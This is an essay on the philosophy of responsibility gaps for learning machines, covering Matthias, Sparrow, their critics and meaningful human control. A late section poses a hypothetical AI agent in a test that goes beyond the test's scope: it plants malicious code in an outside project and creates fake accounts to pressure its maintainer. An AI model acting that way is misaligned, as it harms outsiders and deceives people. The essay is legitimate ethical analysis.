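# Andreas Matthias and the responsibility gap of learning machines

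## The 2004 argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

A responsibility gap is a class of machine actions for which no one can justly hold a human responsible, because no human had enough control over them. In the usual examples, a machine that learns, such as a car or a diagnostic program, does harm that neither its builders nor its users could have foreseen, because its behaviour came partly from experience it gathered after it left the factory. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in September 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The philosopher John Danaher has called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), but researchers still argue over it. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous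 weapons in 2007, and some critics deny that any gap exists.

When the article appeared, Matthias was working as a programmer at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany. He had grown up in Greece and gone to Germany to study law, which he dropped for philosophy. In *Andreas Matthias on Writing About Philosophy*, an interview in Daily Philosophy, he recalls programming by day and writing his doctoral thesis at night and on weekends. He programmed both before and during the doctorate. The German national library's record for *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* (2008), the book version of the thesis, dates the dissertation to 2007, and by 2012 he was already teaching at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. A biographical note to a 2012 interview by Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, therefore cannot be right to place more than ten years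 of software development at Kassel after his doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin. Daily Philosophy gives the length of his programming career as twenty years, which is compatible with the note's "more than ten". He later founded Daily Philosophy, a web magazine for general readers, in 2017 according to the magazine or 2018 according to Lingnan University's *Daily Philosophy (Journal)*.

### Control and the operating manual

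Matthias writes that calling a person responsible for an action may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. It may also mean that others can rightly resent, thank, blame or praise her for it, responses that P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". Matthias holds that in both senses the judgement is just only if she had control over her behaviour and its consequences. He takes this requirement, the control condition, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On his account, she must have known the particular facts surrounding her action and been able to decide freely and select among suitable alternatives.

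Matthias borrows loosely from Fischer and Ravizza, saying only that their work inspired his notion of control. They deny that responsibility requires alternatives. On their view, a person can be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise, as long as it came from her own capacity to respond to reasons. Matthias sets the question of determinism aside. This difference matters little to his argument, because in nearly all his examples people lack the knowledge to foresee what the machine would do. His decision to treat moral and legal responsibility together matters more. Many legal systems impose strict liability, a duty to pay for damage regardless of fault, and this duty does not depend on control. Matthias acknowledges in a note that product liability laws differ between countries, but he does not pursue the point.

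With ordinary machines, the control condition divides responsibility between the manufacturer, who designs, programs and builds the machine, and the operator, who uses it. The operating manual sets the boundary by specifying what the machine will do in normal operation, so the operator can predict and steer it. Matthias argues that an operator who runs the machine as the manual prescribes accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does not behave as the manual specifies, she has lost control through no fault of her own, and the manufacturer is responsible. The manual need not be written down. Everyone in a society that uses candles knows roughly what a candle does, so a man who burns down his house with one in normal use is fully responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

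Some losses fall outside this division. For example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible here. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance.

There are already accidents for which no one is responsible. Matthias argues that the harms of learning machines should not simply be counted among them, because these cases are multiplying as society comes to depend on such machines, and ignoring them would threaten both the consistency of society's moral framework and the foundation of liability in law. In 2012 he put the choice more openly to Reisener and Lehr. When an earthquake brings down a building that met every regulation, no one is to blame. A state could treat some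 of the damage from self-driving cars the same way, or it could look for someone, or something, to carry the responsibility.

### The argument and its premises

In his conclusion Matthias lists five numbered points, which cover the programmer's loss of control, the lack of supervision and society's dependence on learning machines. Condensed, and joined to the control condition from his introduction, they give this argument:

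1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had sufficient control over it.
2. Learning automata, which act without supervision and change their own rules of action while in use, take that control away from manufacturer and operator alike.
3. Human supervision, which could restore the control, is often impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons.
4. Society will not give such machines up.
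5. Therefore a growing class of machine actions leaves no one justly responsible, and moral practice and legislation must address this gap.

The control condition, the loss of control and the lack of supervision are enough to produce a responsibility gap. The claim that society will not give up the machines rules out the simplest way of avoiding that gap, which is not to use them.

Matthias is fairly concrete about the limits of human supervision. A supervisor is of little use when the machine has better information than she does, as with a car's navigation computer or radar-based flight control, or when it handles too many variables too quickly, as in the control of a nuclear power plant. Sometimes people buy the machine because no expert is available. Matthias gives less support for his claim that society depends on such machines. He writes that planetary exploration, traffic control and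 automated medical diagnosis are beyond simple, verifiable algorithms, and that leaving these tasks undone does not seem acceptable to most citizens. That may well be true, but he gives no evidence of what citizens accept.

Matthias proposes no remedy in the article. He ends by saying that society must find a way to address the gap, and he proposed giving some machines a legal status only later. A successful remedy would not show that he had been wrong about the problem. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a philosophical paper on conversational programs, treats a gap that a new law fills as having existed before the law.

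### From coder to creator of software organisms

Most of the article defends the claim that people have lost control. Matthias goes through programming techniques one by one and considers what the programmer can still see and change.

A programmer has full control over conventional code, such as a program in C. She wrote every statement, and she can inspect the machine's memory at any moment and add, remove or replace individual statements. She can explain the algorithm, and an outsider can check her explanation. Every error is therefore hers, and she can find and fix it.

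Symbolic systems store knowledge as explicit facts and rules, such as rules for diagnosing a faulty motor. The programmer writes the rules, but a run-time system determines the order in which it applies them as it searches for deductions. She may not know how it searches, and she no longer controls the flow of execution. Matthias does not think this is a big problem, because she can still read every stored fact and rule, including those the system has added itself, and correct the wrong ones.

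Artificial neural networks have no readable store of information. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until example inputs produce the desired outputs. Afterwards, the only record of what the network has learned is a matrix of numbers, possibly a very large one. The trainer can present test patterns and watch the outputs, but she cannot look up what information the network holds or, which Matthias considers even more important, what information it lacks. She may be unable to state the distinction she has trained the network to make, since networks can learn distinctions for which no one can write down a rule. She still chooses the architecture and decides what the inputs and outputs mean, and the network does not change while she tests it after training.

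Reinforcement learning removes even that advantage. The system tries out actions, measures the results and adjusts its own parameters, and the systems Matthias has in mind keep doing this while in use. Testing them therefore has limited value, because the system will have changed by the time anyone relies on the result. The designer also has to permit errors, because the system would stop improving without them.

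Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, the programmer generates a large population of random sequences of "left" and "right", discards those that run into walls or go in circles, and recombines the more successful ones until some sequence reaches the exit. She does not write the solution, but she chooses the symbols and knows what each one means. In genetic programming, the programs themselves evolve, and Matthias says that the designer loses even this minimal control. This slightly overstates the loss, because someone still has to choose the building blocks of the evolving programs and the measure of success, and a person can in principle read the resulting code, however tangled. But the designer does not know, as an author would, why the code is as it is.

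The designer of an autonomous agent can lose the ability to intervene, even if its code is perfectly readable. The agent moves and acts without supervision in some space, such as the internet for a search engine's indexing program or an apartment for a robotic vacuum cleaner. Because it acts out of her sight, she may hear of a fault too late to step in. Matthias treats this as the last stage in a steady progression from coder to creator of "software organisms". It seems better to separate the ability to intervene from the ability to inspect the machine, because a designer can lose either ability while keeping the other.

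The programmer gives up control partly to the machine and partly to its surroundings. When a machine keeps learning in use, the many people and situations it encounters shape what it does. Matthias thinks nobody can typically predict or control their influence.

### The elevator on floor 34

Matthias's most developed example is the adaptive elevator, which analyses a building's traffic to keep waiting times low. Such elevators were already in regular use in 2004, and he cites product descriptions from Otis and Schindler. Suppose one leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a business meeting and considerable financial damage follows. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed the parameters of its own program since delivery to suit the building. Nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the wait, so the manufacturer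 is not justly responsible for it, and no one else is an obvious candidate.

An elevator system that had finished learning before delivery would avoid the problem, but it would work less well. Matthias imagines a tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators, and a week-long conference on floor 34. Idle cars should wait at that floor only during that week. The system has to discover this for itself through trials, some of which will turn out badly. A stranded passenger would call such a trial a mistake, but as part of the learning procedure it is the exploration of another possible solution. The system cannot work without errors of this sort. Matthias contrasts this with the usual view of technology, in which a correctly made machine is free of errors and any error is the programmer's.

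The manufacturer does know how his elevators perform on the whole. It may even be possible to prove mathematically that the learning procedure will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time. In a footnote, Matthias considers such a statistic, that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He dismisses it because it does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He seems to think that responsibility concerns a particular event. No one can tell from the statistic which elevator will strand which passenger, or when, and without that knowledge no one could have prevented the failure.

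This is too quick, because a manufacturer who has such a figure knows the risk his product carries, and people are ordinarily responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls that a different point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. He is right that the point is different, but critics of the gap have pressed it ever since.

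Another weakness of the example is that a system that minimises overall waiting time can strand the executive even when it has nothing left to learn. If some arrangement of the cars saves ten seconds on each of 1,000 journeys, it saves almost three hours in total, which outweighs a single wait of thirty minutes. The long wait then follows from the goal that the manufacturer chose. He could have added a fixed rule, outside the learned part of the program, that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. Matthias does not discuss limits of this kind. They would give the manufacturer some control over the worst outcomes, which are the ones people want someone to answer for, although the elevator would still be unpredictable in detail.

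The article's other cases follow the same pattern. In another case set on Mars, a vehicle stores images of the terrain with an estimate of how easy each stretch was to cross. It drives into a hole because of what it has learned there, and its programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented. The next case is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. It very rarely misses a cancer but raises more false alarms, and Matthias holds that its programmer has done the best he could. In the last case, an imagined advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power and injures a small child in a collision. The cancer program fits the argument least well, since its false alarms are the foreseen result of a deliberate choice.

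### The technical premises and the systems of 2026

Many of the language models in use in 2026 are not learning automata in Matthias's sense, because their developers fix the weights after training and conversations with users do not change them. Matthias expected that practically useful machines would have to learn during operation, which has turned out to be false as a general claim. Fixed weights give developers more control. They can test the model for as long as they like, and if they have kept the inputs and settings, they can often reproduce a failure and study it.

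These models still vary in behaviour, because a model's output depends on its context: the user's words, the developer's instructions, and whatever documents or results from other programs the system supplies. Some systems also keep notes from one session to the next, and these resemble the learning Mars vehicle. The part of the vehicle that changed was its database, and Matthias based the programmer's defence on facts that the vehicle had added to it after reaching Mars.

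Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) observe in *Update Opacity* that developers also routinely update deployed models to keep them working correctly, and that users may then be unable to understand why the same input yields a different output. Here people, not the machine, change the rules of action, so the manufacturer keeps a power that Matthias thought manufacturers were losing. The operator is worse off, because her manual is now out of date through nothing she did. By Matthias's own reasoning about manuals, that should move responsibility back to the manufacturer, so an update alone does not open a gap.

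The unpredictability premise still holds for a model that does not learn in use, because nobody can test a fixed model on more than a tiny fraction of the inputs it might receive. Matthias came close to this version of the premise when he told Reisener and Lehr that a programmer can test a self-driving car very extensively and still not foresee every traffic situation. This version brings the argument closer to ordinary engineering, since bridges and aircraft also meet conditions that nobody tested. But engineers can usually say in advance roughly what load will break a bridge, while nobody can yet say with confidence what conditions will make a large neural network fail.

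The description of neural networks as black boxes needs more correction. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has partly opened them in 2025 and 2026. Researchers can pick out internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and they can change a model's output by strengthening or suppressing these patterns. Behaviour is therefore no longer the only evidence of what a network contains. But finding a pattern shows only that the network holds a certain piece of information. To show that the network lacks a piece of information, a researcher would have to account for the whole network, and Matthias gave more weight to the inability to show this. These methods also help manufacturers more than operators, because a manufacturer can examine the model's weights, while an operator who reaches the model over the internet usually cannot.

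The claim about supervision holds up well for human supervisors, since present systems can produce far more than a person could check in the time available. Matthias did not consider supervision by other programs. A simple fixed rule, like the five-minute limit on the elevator, can do some of the supervising and remain fully under its author's control. If the supervising program is itself a trained network, the question of who controls it comes up again.

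The prediction that society would not give up such machines was a good one. In 2023 Matthias told The Irish Times that people had brought more and more unpredictable AI into their lives, and that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss". But predicting what people will do doesn't settle who should answer for it. In a note on the cancer program, Matthias says that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it assumes the benefits outweigh the risks. If so, people made that decision knowing it would cause some harm. They may well satisfy the control condition for the decision, even where nobody satisfies it for the particular harm.

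## Killer robots and the dispute over whether the gap exists

Matthias expected society to keep its learning machines and change its rules to suit them. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, reached a different conclusion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that armies should not use these weapons if nobody can justly be held responsible for what they do.

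Sparrow's example is an aircraft, flown by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial in this case.

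### Sparrow's argument

Condensed, the argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally bear just responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The officer who sends it into battle is not responsible for its choices either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
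5. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow rests the first premise mainly on respect. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also has practical reasons, since a war-crimes trial needs a defendant. He accepts that every war includes some accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

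Sparrow thinks the programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on the risk, much as Matthias's operator does by following the manual. More importantly, a weapon that learns may make choices its makers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

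The officer is a more natural candidate for responsibility. When artillery shells land off target, the commander who ordered the firing answers for the deaths, and Sparrow grants that the same would hold for a weapon that was merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. If the weapon really chooses, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and it would be unfair to punish him for its choice. Most of the argument depends on this step, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which the weapon could have chosen otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

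Sparrow holds that it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering has to be real enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged the machine if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. One that did would be a moral person, and its destruction would be as bad as a soldier's death, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to fight in a soldier's place.

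Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child can make decisions that no commander controls, yet does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow thinks robots may likewise become more than tools without being moral agents, and may remain so for a long time. An army could still punish the commanding officer, but it would then be treating its own officers unjustly in order to be fair to its enemies.

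Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow doubts the requirement would last, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions and an enemy can jam the radio link. Once one country drops it, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. He therefore agrees with Matthias about what people will probably do, but Matthias wants new rules for the machines, while Sparrow wants to keep the existing rule and forgo the weapons. Besides the gap, Sparrow's conclusion depends on the premise about just war, and Matthias's depends on the claim that society cannot do without the machines, which is harder to believe of a weapon than of a diagnostic program.

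### What kind of machine opens a gap

The two philosophers also have different machines in mind. For Matthias, a responsibility gap arises when people cannot foresee or control what a machine will do, which can happen even with an elevator. Sparrow thinks it arises only when the machine is in some sense the author of its act. In the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he says that the operator of a remote-controlled drone is simply the person who kills. He likens a robot that reacts automatically to a landmine, and holds whoever designed it, placed it or ordered its use responsible. He applies this even to a robot with a very sophisticated computer that tracks and attacks targets, provided it lacks consciousness and volition. He saw no existing military robot that came close to deciding for itself.

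By this standard, Matthias's elevator is in the same category as a landmine, and Sparrow would look for a responsible person. Citing the two articles together for a single "responsibility gap" makes them sound more alike than they are.

As a fallback, Sparrow says in the same interview that if armies do use weapons that decide for themselves, they must hold the commander strictly liable, even though he may then answer for acts he could not have foreseen. He argues that a commander whose troops disobey him can escape moral responsibility if he took all feasible steps to prevent it, because the responsibility passes to the troops, but that it cannot pass to a machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Consent would make this fairer to that person,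 but it is less clear that it would make them guilty of anything, just as someone who volunteers to go to prison for a friend's crime has not committed it.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) gives the responsibility argument much less weight. He still thinks that questions of responsibility arise for the most sophisticated machines, but he calls the argument controversial and suspects that it depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he now uses. His current definition requires only that a weapon choose targets without oversight and remain somewhat unpredictable even when it works perfectly. He writes that some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency and would just transmit their commanders' intentions.

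Sparrow now bases his case for a ban on respect for the enemy. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war, a person who kills must relate to the victim as a fellow human being. That relation is missing if the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the relation exists, but sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt, as mutilating a corpse does. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow takes public hostility to killer robots as evidence of the present convention. He concedes in a note that this argument would no longer hold if people got used to the weapons.

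### The tolerated rate of failure

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend killer robots against Sparrow's original argument, beginning with the child soldiers. They see no responsibility gap there, because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, just like giving a learner the keys to a car and letting her drive alone. Sending out a robot that is nearly but not fully competent is negligent too.

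This argument is convincing where unjust killings are the likely result. It is less convincing where the robot is more reliable than the soldiers it replaces, because sending it is then not obviously negligent. For that case, Simpson and Müller rely on what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Setting it means weighing the cost of a safer system against the system's value, the harm failures would do, and who would suffer that harm.

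A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and survive an earthquake of magnitude 5. If someone drives a 7-ton truck onto it and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building it to withstand such rain would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

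Public authorities would have to set the standard for killer robots, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robots only under the specified conditions. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by their own failure. If the standard allowed some error, say one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants, some civilians would die without anyone being to blame.

Whether the standard may allow any such deaths depends on how the weapon redistributes risk. Simpson and Müller take a population of 20 million people and compare several policies, some of them from the philosopher James Lenman:

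| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce the risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce the risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it makes one million people five times less safe for the benefit of others, whereas reducing it unequally makes nobody less safe. Simpson and Müller argue that killer robots can reduce risk unequally in this way, by keeping the army's own soldiers out of danger and putting the enemy's civilians in less danger than human troops would. They therefore require the risk to civilians to be lower than with an all-human force and as low as is technologically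 feasible.

The dispute depends heavily on how killer robots compare with human troops. Simpson and Müller liken the robots to a dam that protects a valley from floods but could itself burst. This analogy is too favorable to the army, because a council that builds a dam does not also cause the floods. Sparrow similarly argues that when civilians say they would prefer robots to soldiers, their consent justifies little, because the army has given them a choice between two threats. The comparison with troops also assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each operation but led governments to launch three times as many operations, the total risk would rise by half. Simpson and Müller call the worry that robots make war too likely a serious one, but do not resolve it.

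Simpson and Müller only partly answer Matthias's point that overall statistics do not settle who is responsible for one stranded passenger. They discuss mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations, and suppose that the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000. When a patient called Andy hallucinates, his case alone cannot show whether the drug meets that standard. If it does, the company may owe Andy compensation, but nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore agree with Matthias that there may be no one to blame for a single harm, and they mention automated elevators as machines that could produce this result. Unlike him, they find this acceptable, provided that people have properly answered for the risk.

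That seems right for elevators and most medicines, but it is harder to apply to machines that keep learning. A drug's composition stays the same after a regulator licenses it, whereas a learning machine's failure rate may change. In war, an opponent also looks for conditions in which the robot fails. Regulators could keep measuring the failure rate after deployment, which would catch a slow change but might miss a sudden one.

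### No gap, a welcome gap or too many responsible people

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides writers into those who doubt that the gap exists, those who accept it without much concern, and those who find it worrying. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He distinguishes between saying that an act reflects on an agent, asking the agent for reasons, and blaming or punishing the agent. A machine might be a suitable target for one of these responses but not the others.

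Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's case as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm traces back to a human, there is no gap. If neither a human nor the machine is a fitting target for responsibility, the demand that someone be responsible was mistaken, and there is still no gap.

The best reply is that the second half of the dilemma, in which nobody is to blame, is a responsibility gap even if Tigard does not call it one. He may be right that nobody should look for a culprit where there is none. But if Sparrow's first premise is true, the absence of a culprit is a reason not to use the weapon, and reclassifying the demand for one does not remove that reason. Tigard's distinctions are more useful for narrowing the dispute, because several people may owe an explanation for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it.

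Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some of them are good. He starts from tragic choices, in which values conflict and any decision leaves something to regret. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the other. People cope by denying the conflict, accepting responsibility for the choice, or handing the choice to someone else. Delegating often just moves the burden to another person, as when Facebook employs moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine can take over the choice without suffering from it, but society gets this benefit only if it doesn't then insist on finding a human to blame.

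Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile. Bombing surrendering soldiers is not a tragic choice, and neither is leaving an executive on the 34th floor. Even in a hospital, someone has to decide how a program should rank patients, so some of the burden returns to the people who design or approve it. The doctor is relieved, but the family of the patient who was not saved may lose the one person who could have explained the decision. Danaher's argument is strongest as a warning against blaming people harshly for choices that had no good outcome.

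Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces too much responsibility. He is concerned with answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents may demand an account from him.

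In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. The engineer and the owner are both answerable, and in a real case the testers, regulators and executives might be as well. This creates a practical problem, because the victim cannot hold everyone to account and choosing a few would be arbitrary.

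Matthias counted the ability to explain oneself as one sense of responsibility and held that it too requires control. Kiener disagrees, and the lorry driver is a good counterexample. Kiener recognises that this still leaves the question of blame, but he argues that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed, and that a working system of answerability would remove the need for blame where nobody was at fault.

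This is plausible for the car. In Sparrow's case, every engineer and officer involved could tell the dead soldiers' families why they built or launched the aircraft, but the families still would not learn why it bombed men who were surrendering, because the reason for the attack was the machine's. Kiener gives the families many people to question, and whether that is enough depends on how much they want that particular decision explained.

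Some still deny that the gap exists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap.

### Whom people blame

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen put a version of Sparrow's bombing case to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), they report that participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it.

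The finding is evidence against assuming that people will calmly accept a harm without a culprit. It also suggests that a company or an army might escape some blame simply because its machine seems to be the one that acted, a risk the philosophers mostly overlook. It cannot show that blaming the machine is just, because people have also blamed animals and the weather, and a majority in three countries could be making the same mistake. Such data are more relevant to Sparrow's later argument, because it appeals to what people currently regard as disrespectful.

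### A hypothetical attack by an AI agent

A hypothetical case shows how the positions differ. A public institute runs a cybersecurity test on an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent submits malicious code to a software project outside the test and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Some of the project's users install the code and lose data.

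Several human decisions came first. A company trained the model and made it available for testing. The people responsible for the test chose a task that called for attacks, gave the model internet access, and ran it with its cybersecurity safeguards off. The philosophers do not discuss this case, so what follows is this report's application of their arguments.

Matthias's argument applies only weakly here. People test a model in this way because they think it might do something harmful, and these testers could have cut off its internet access. They had enough control to prevent the whole class of outcomes, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted the fake accounts.

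Sparrow's distinction between a landmine and a machine that decides for itself is harder to apply. Suppose the testers ask the model about such an attack, and it calls the attack harmful but attacks anyway when they run the test again. An agent that can state a moral judgement without acting on it looks a little like Sparrow's child soldier. But this behaviour doesn't show that the model can suffer, and it seems safer to treat the model like his landmine and hold the people who set up the test responsible.

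On Simpson and Müller's account, someone should have set an acceptable rate of attacks on outsiders before the test began. That rate would have to be close to zero, since the maintainer had not agreed to the risk and an isolated network would have removed most of it. Danaher's defence of gaps does not apply, because nobody faced a tragic conflict that required exposing a stranger to the model.

Tigard's and Kiener's views fit the aftermath best. The testers could call the fake accounts dishonest, which would attribute a fault to the model without suggesting it be punished. On Kiener's view, the people at the institute and the company who contributed to the harm would owe the maintainer and the users an explanation, because they had a duty to guard against it.

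The case would be harder if an ordinary business had been using the agent for routine work, with the safeguards on and the developer's instructions followed. The business would resemble Matthias's operator who follows the manual. The developer could say that it had tested the model thoroughly and disclosed a low rate of such failures. Simpson and Müller would ask whether that rate was acceptable and who had approved it. No public authority has yet set an acceptable failure rate for most uses of AI agents.

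## Filling the gap with human control or with legal status for machines

Anyone who wants to fill the responsibility gap first has to say what kind of responsibility is missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds and argue that Matthias dealt with only one, culpability.

### Four gaps in one accident

One accident can illustrate all four. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if needed, but did not react in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

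Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. A culpability gap opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The operator would have had an excuse if she had been watching the road and the car had swerved without warning. In that case, an engineer who had worked on a single component might have had one too.

Moral accountability is the duty to answer other people's "why" questions. The engineers cannot fulfill it if they are unable to explain to the operator, or to each other, why the car did not stop. Public accountability is the duty of public agents to justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies, and they could hardly justify that decision if only Uber understood how the cars behaved.

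Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. People fall short of it when they do not recognise the duty or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager at Uber who thought only about technical progress would be an example.

None of these gaps requires a learning machine. Large bureaucracies have long produced them by dividing decisions among so many people that nobody answers for the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject what they call fatalism, the view that the gap is new and intractable, and they name Matthias as its best example. The label does not suit him well, because although he thought the problem was new, he asked society to solve it and had proposed a legal solution long before they wrote.

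Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Simpson and Müller deflationists for accepting a tolerance level for failures. They object that nobody yet knows how to set such a level for AI, as engineers do for bridges, so Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. They also fear that a standard of "as low as technologically feasible" would leave the decision to engineers, whereas courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. The second objection is weaker because Simpson and Müller give the decision to public authorities, although those authorities would depend heavily on engineers' advice.

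Solutionism is the belief that a new technique or law will be enough to fill the gap. Making an AI system explainable may help only a few experts, long after the accident, and it does not give anyone the power to prevent the next one. Explainability is also not always necessary, since a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road can be culpable without understanding its software. New liability laws determine who pays, but a rich company may simply pay, and the law rarely punishes risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm.

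### Tracking and tracing

Their own proposal is meaningful human control, a standard for designing systems so that their behaviour answers to human reasons and someone can trace it to a human who understands it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into a philosophical theory with two necessary conditions, which they adapted from Fischer and Ravizza, the source of Matthias's control condition:

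- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

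"System" here includes the people and institutions around the machine. Tracking also requires the system to respond to the relevant facts, a condition Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system would have to register children if they were present at a target and register none if they were absent. It must do both across a wide range of situations, so a good record is not enough. They cite an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

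Uber's car failed to track reasons in much the same way. Its software responded to pedestrians where its designers expected them, but the reason to brake for a person applies anywhere on the road. Better sensors are one possible remedy, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians might also remain under meaningful control if it drove in a separate lane that pedestrians cannot enter.

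Tracking is harder to judge when people's reasons conflict. The car did serve Uber's aim of testing unfinished technology on public roads. Whether it tracked the relevant reasons therefore depends on whose reasons ought to count, and the tracking condition does not specify this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it. They consider meaningful control necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

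Tracing fails when no single person has both kinds of understanding. In their military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Something similar could happen with a car if the managers understood the technology but did not feel obliged to prevent accidents, and the operator wanted to prevent them but lacked the training.

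Santoni de Sio and Mecacci nevertheless think it fair, at least provisionally, to assign some culpability for the crash to Uber and Arizona's authorities. If they are right, the prosecution overlooked culpable people, and the crash is a better example of misplaced blame than of Matthias's gap.

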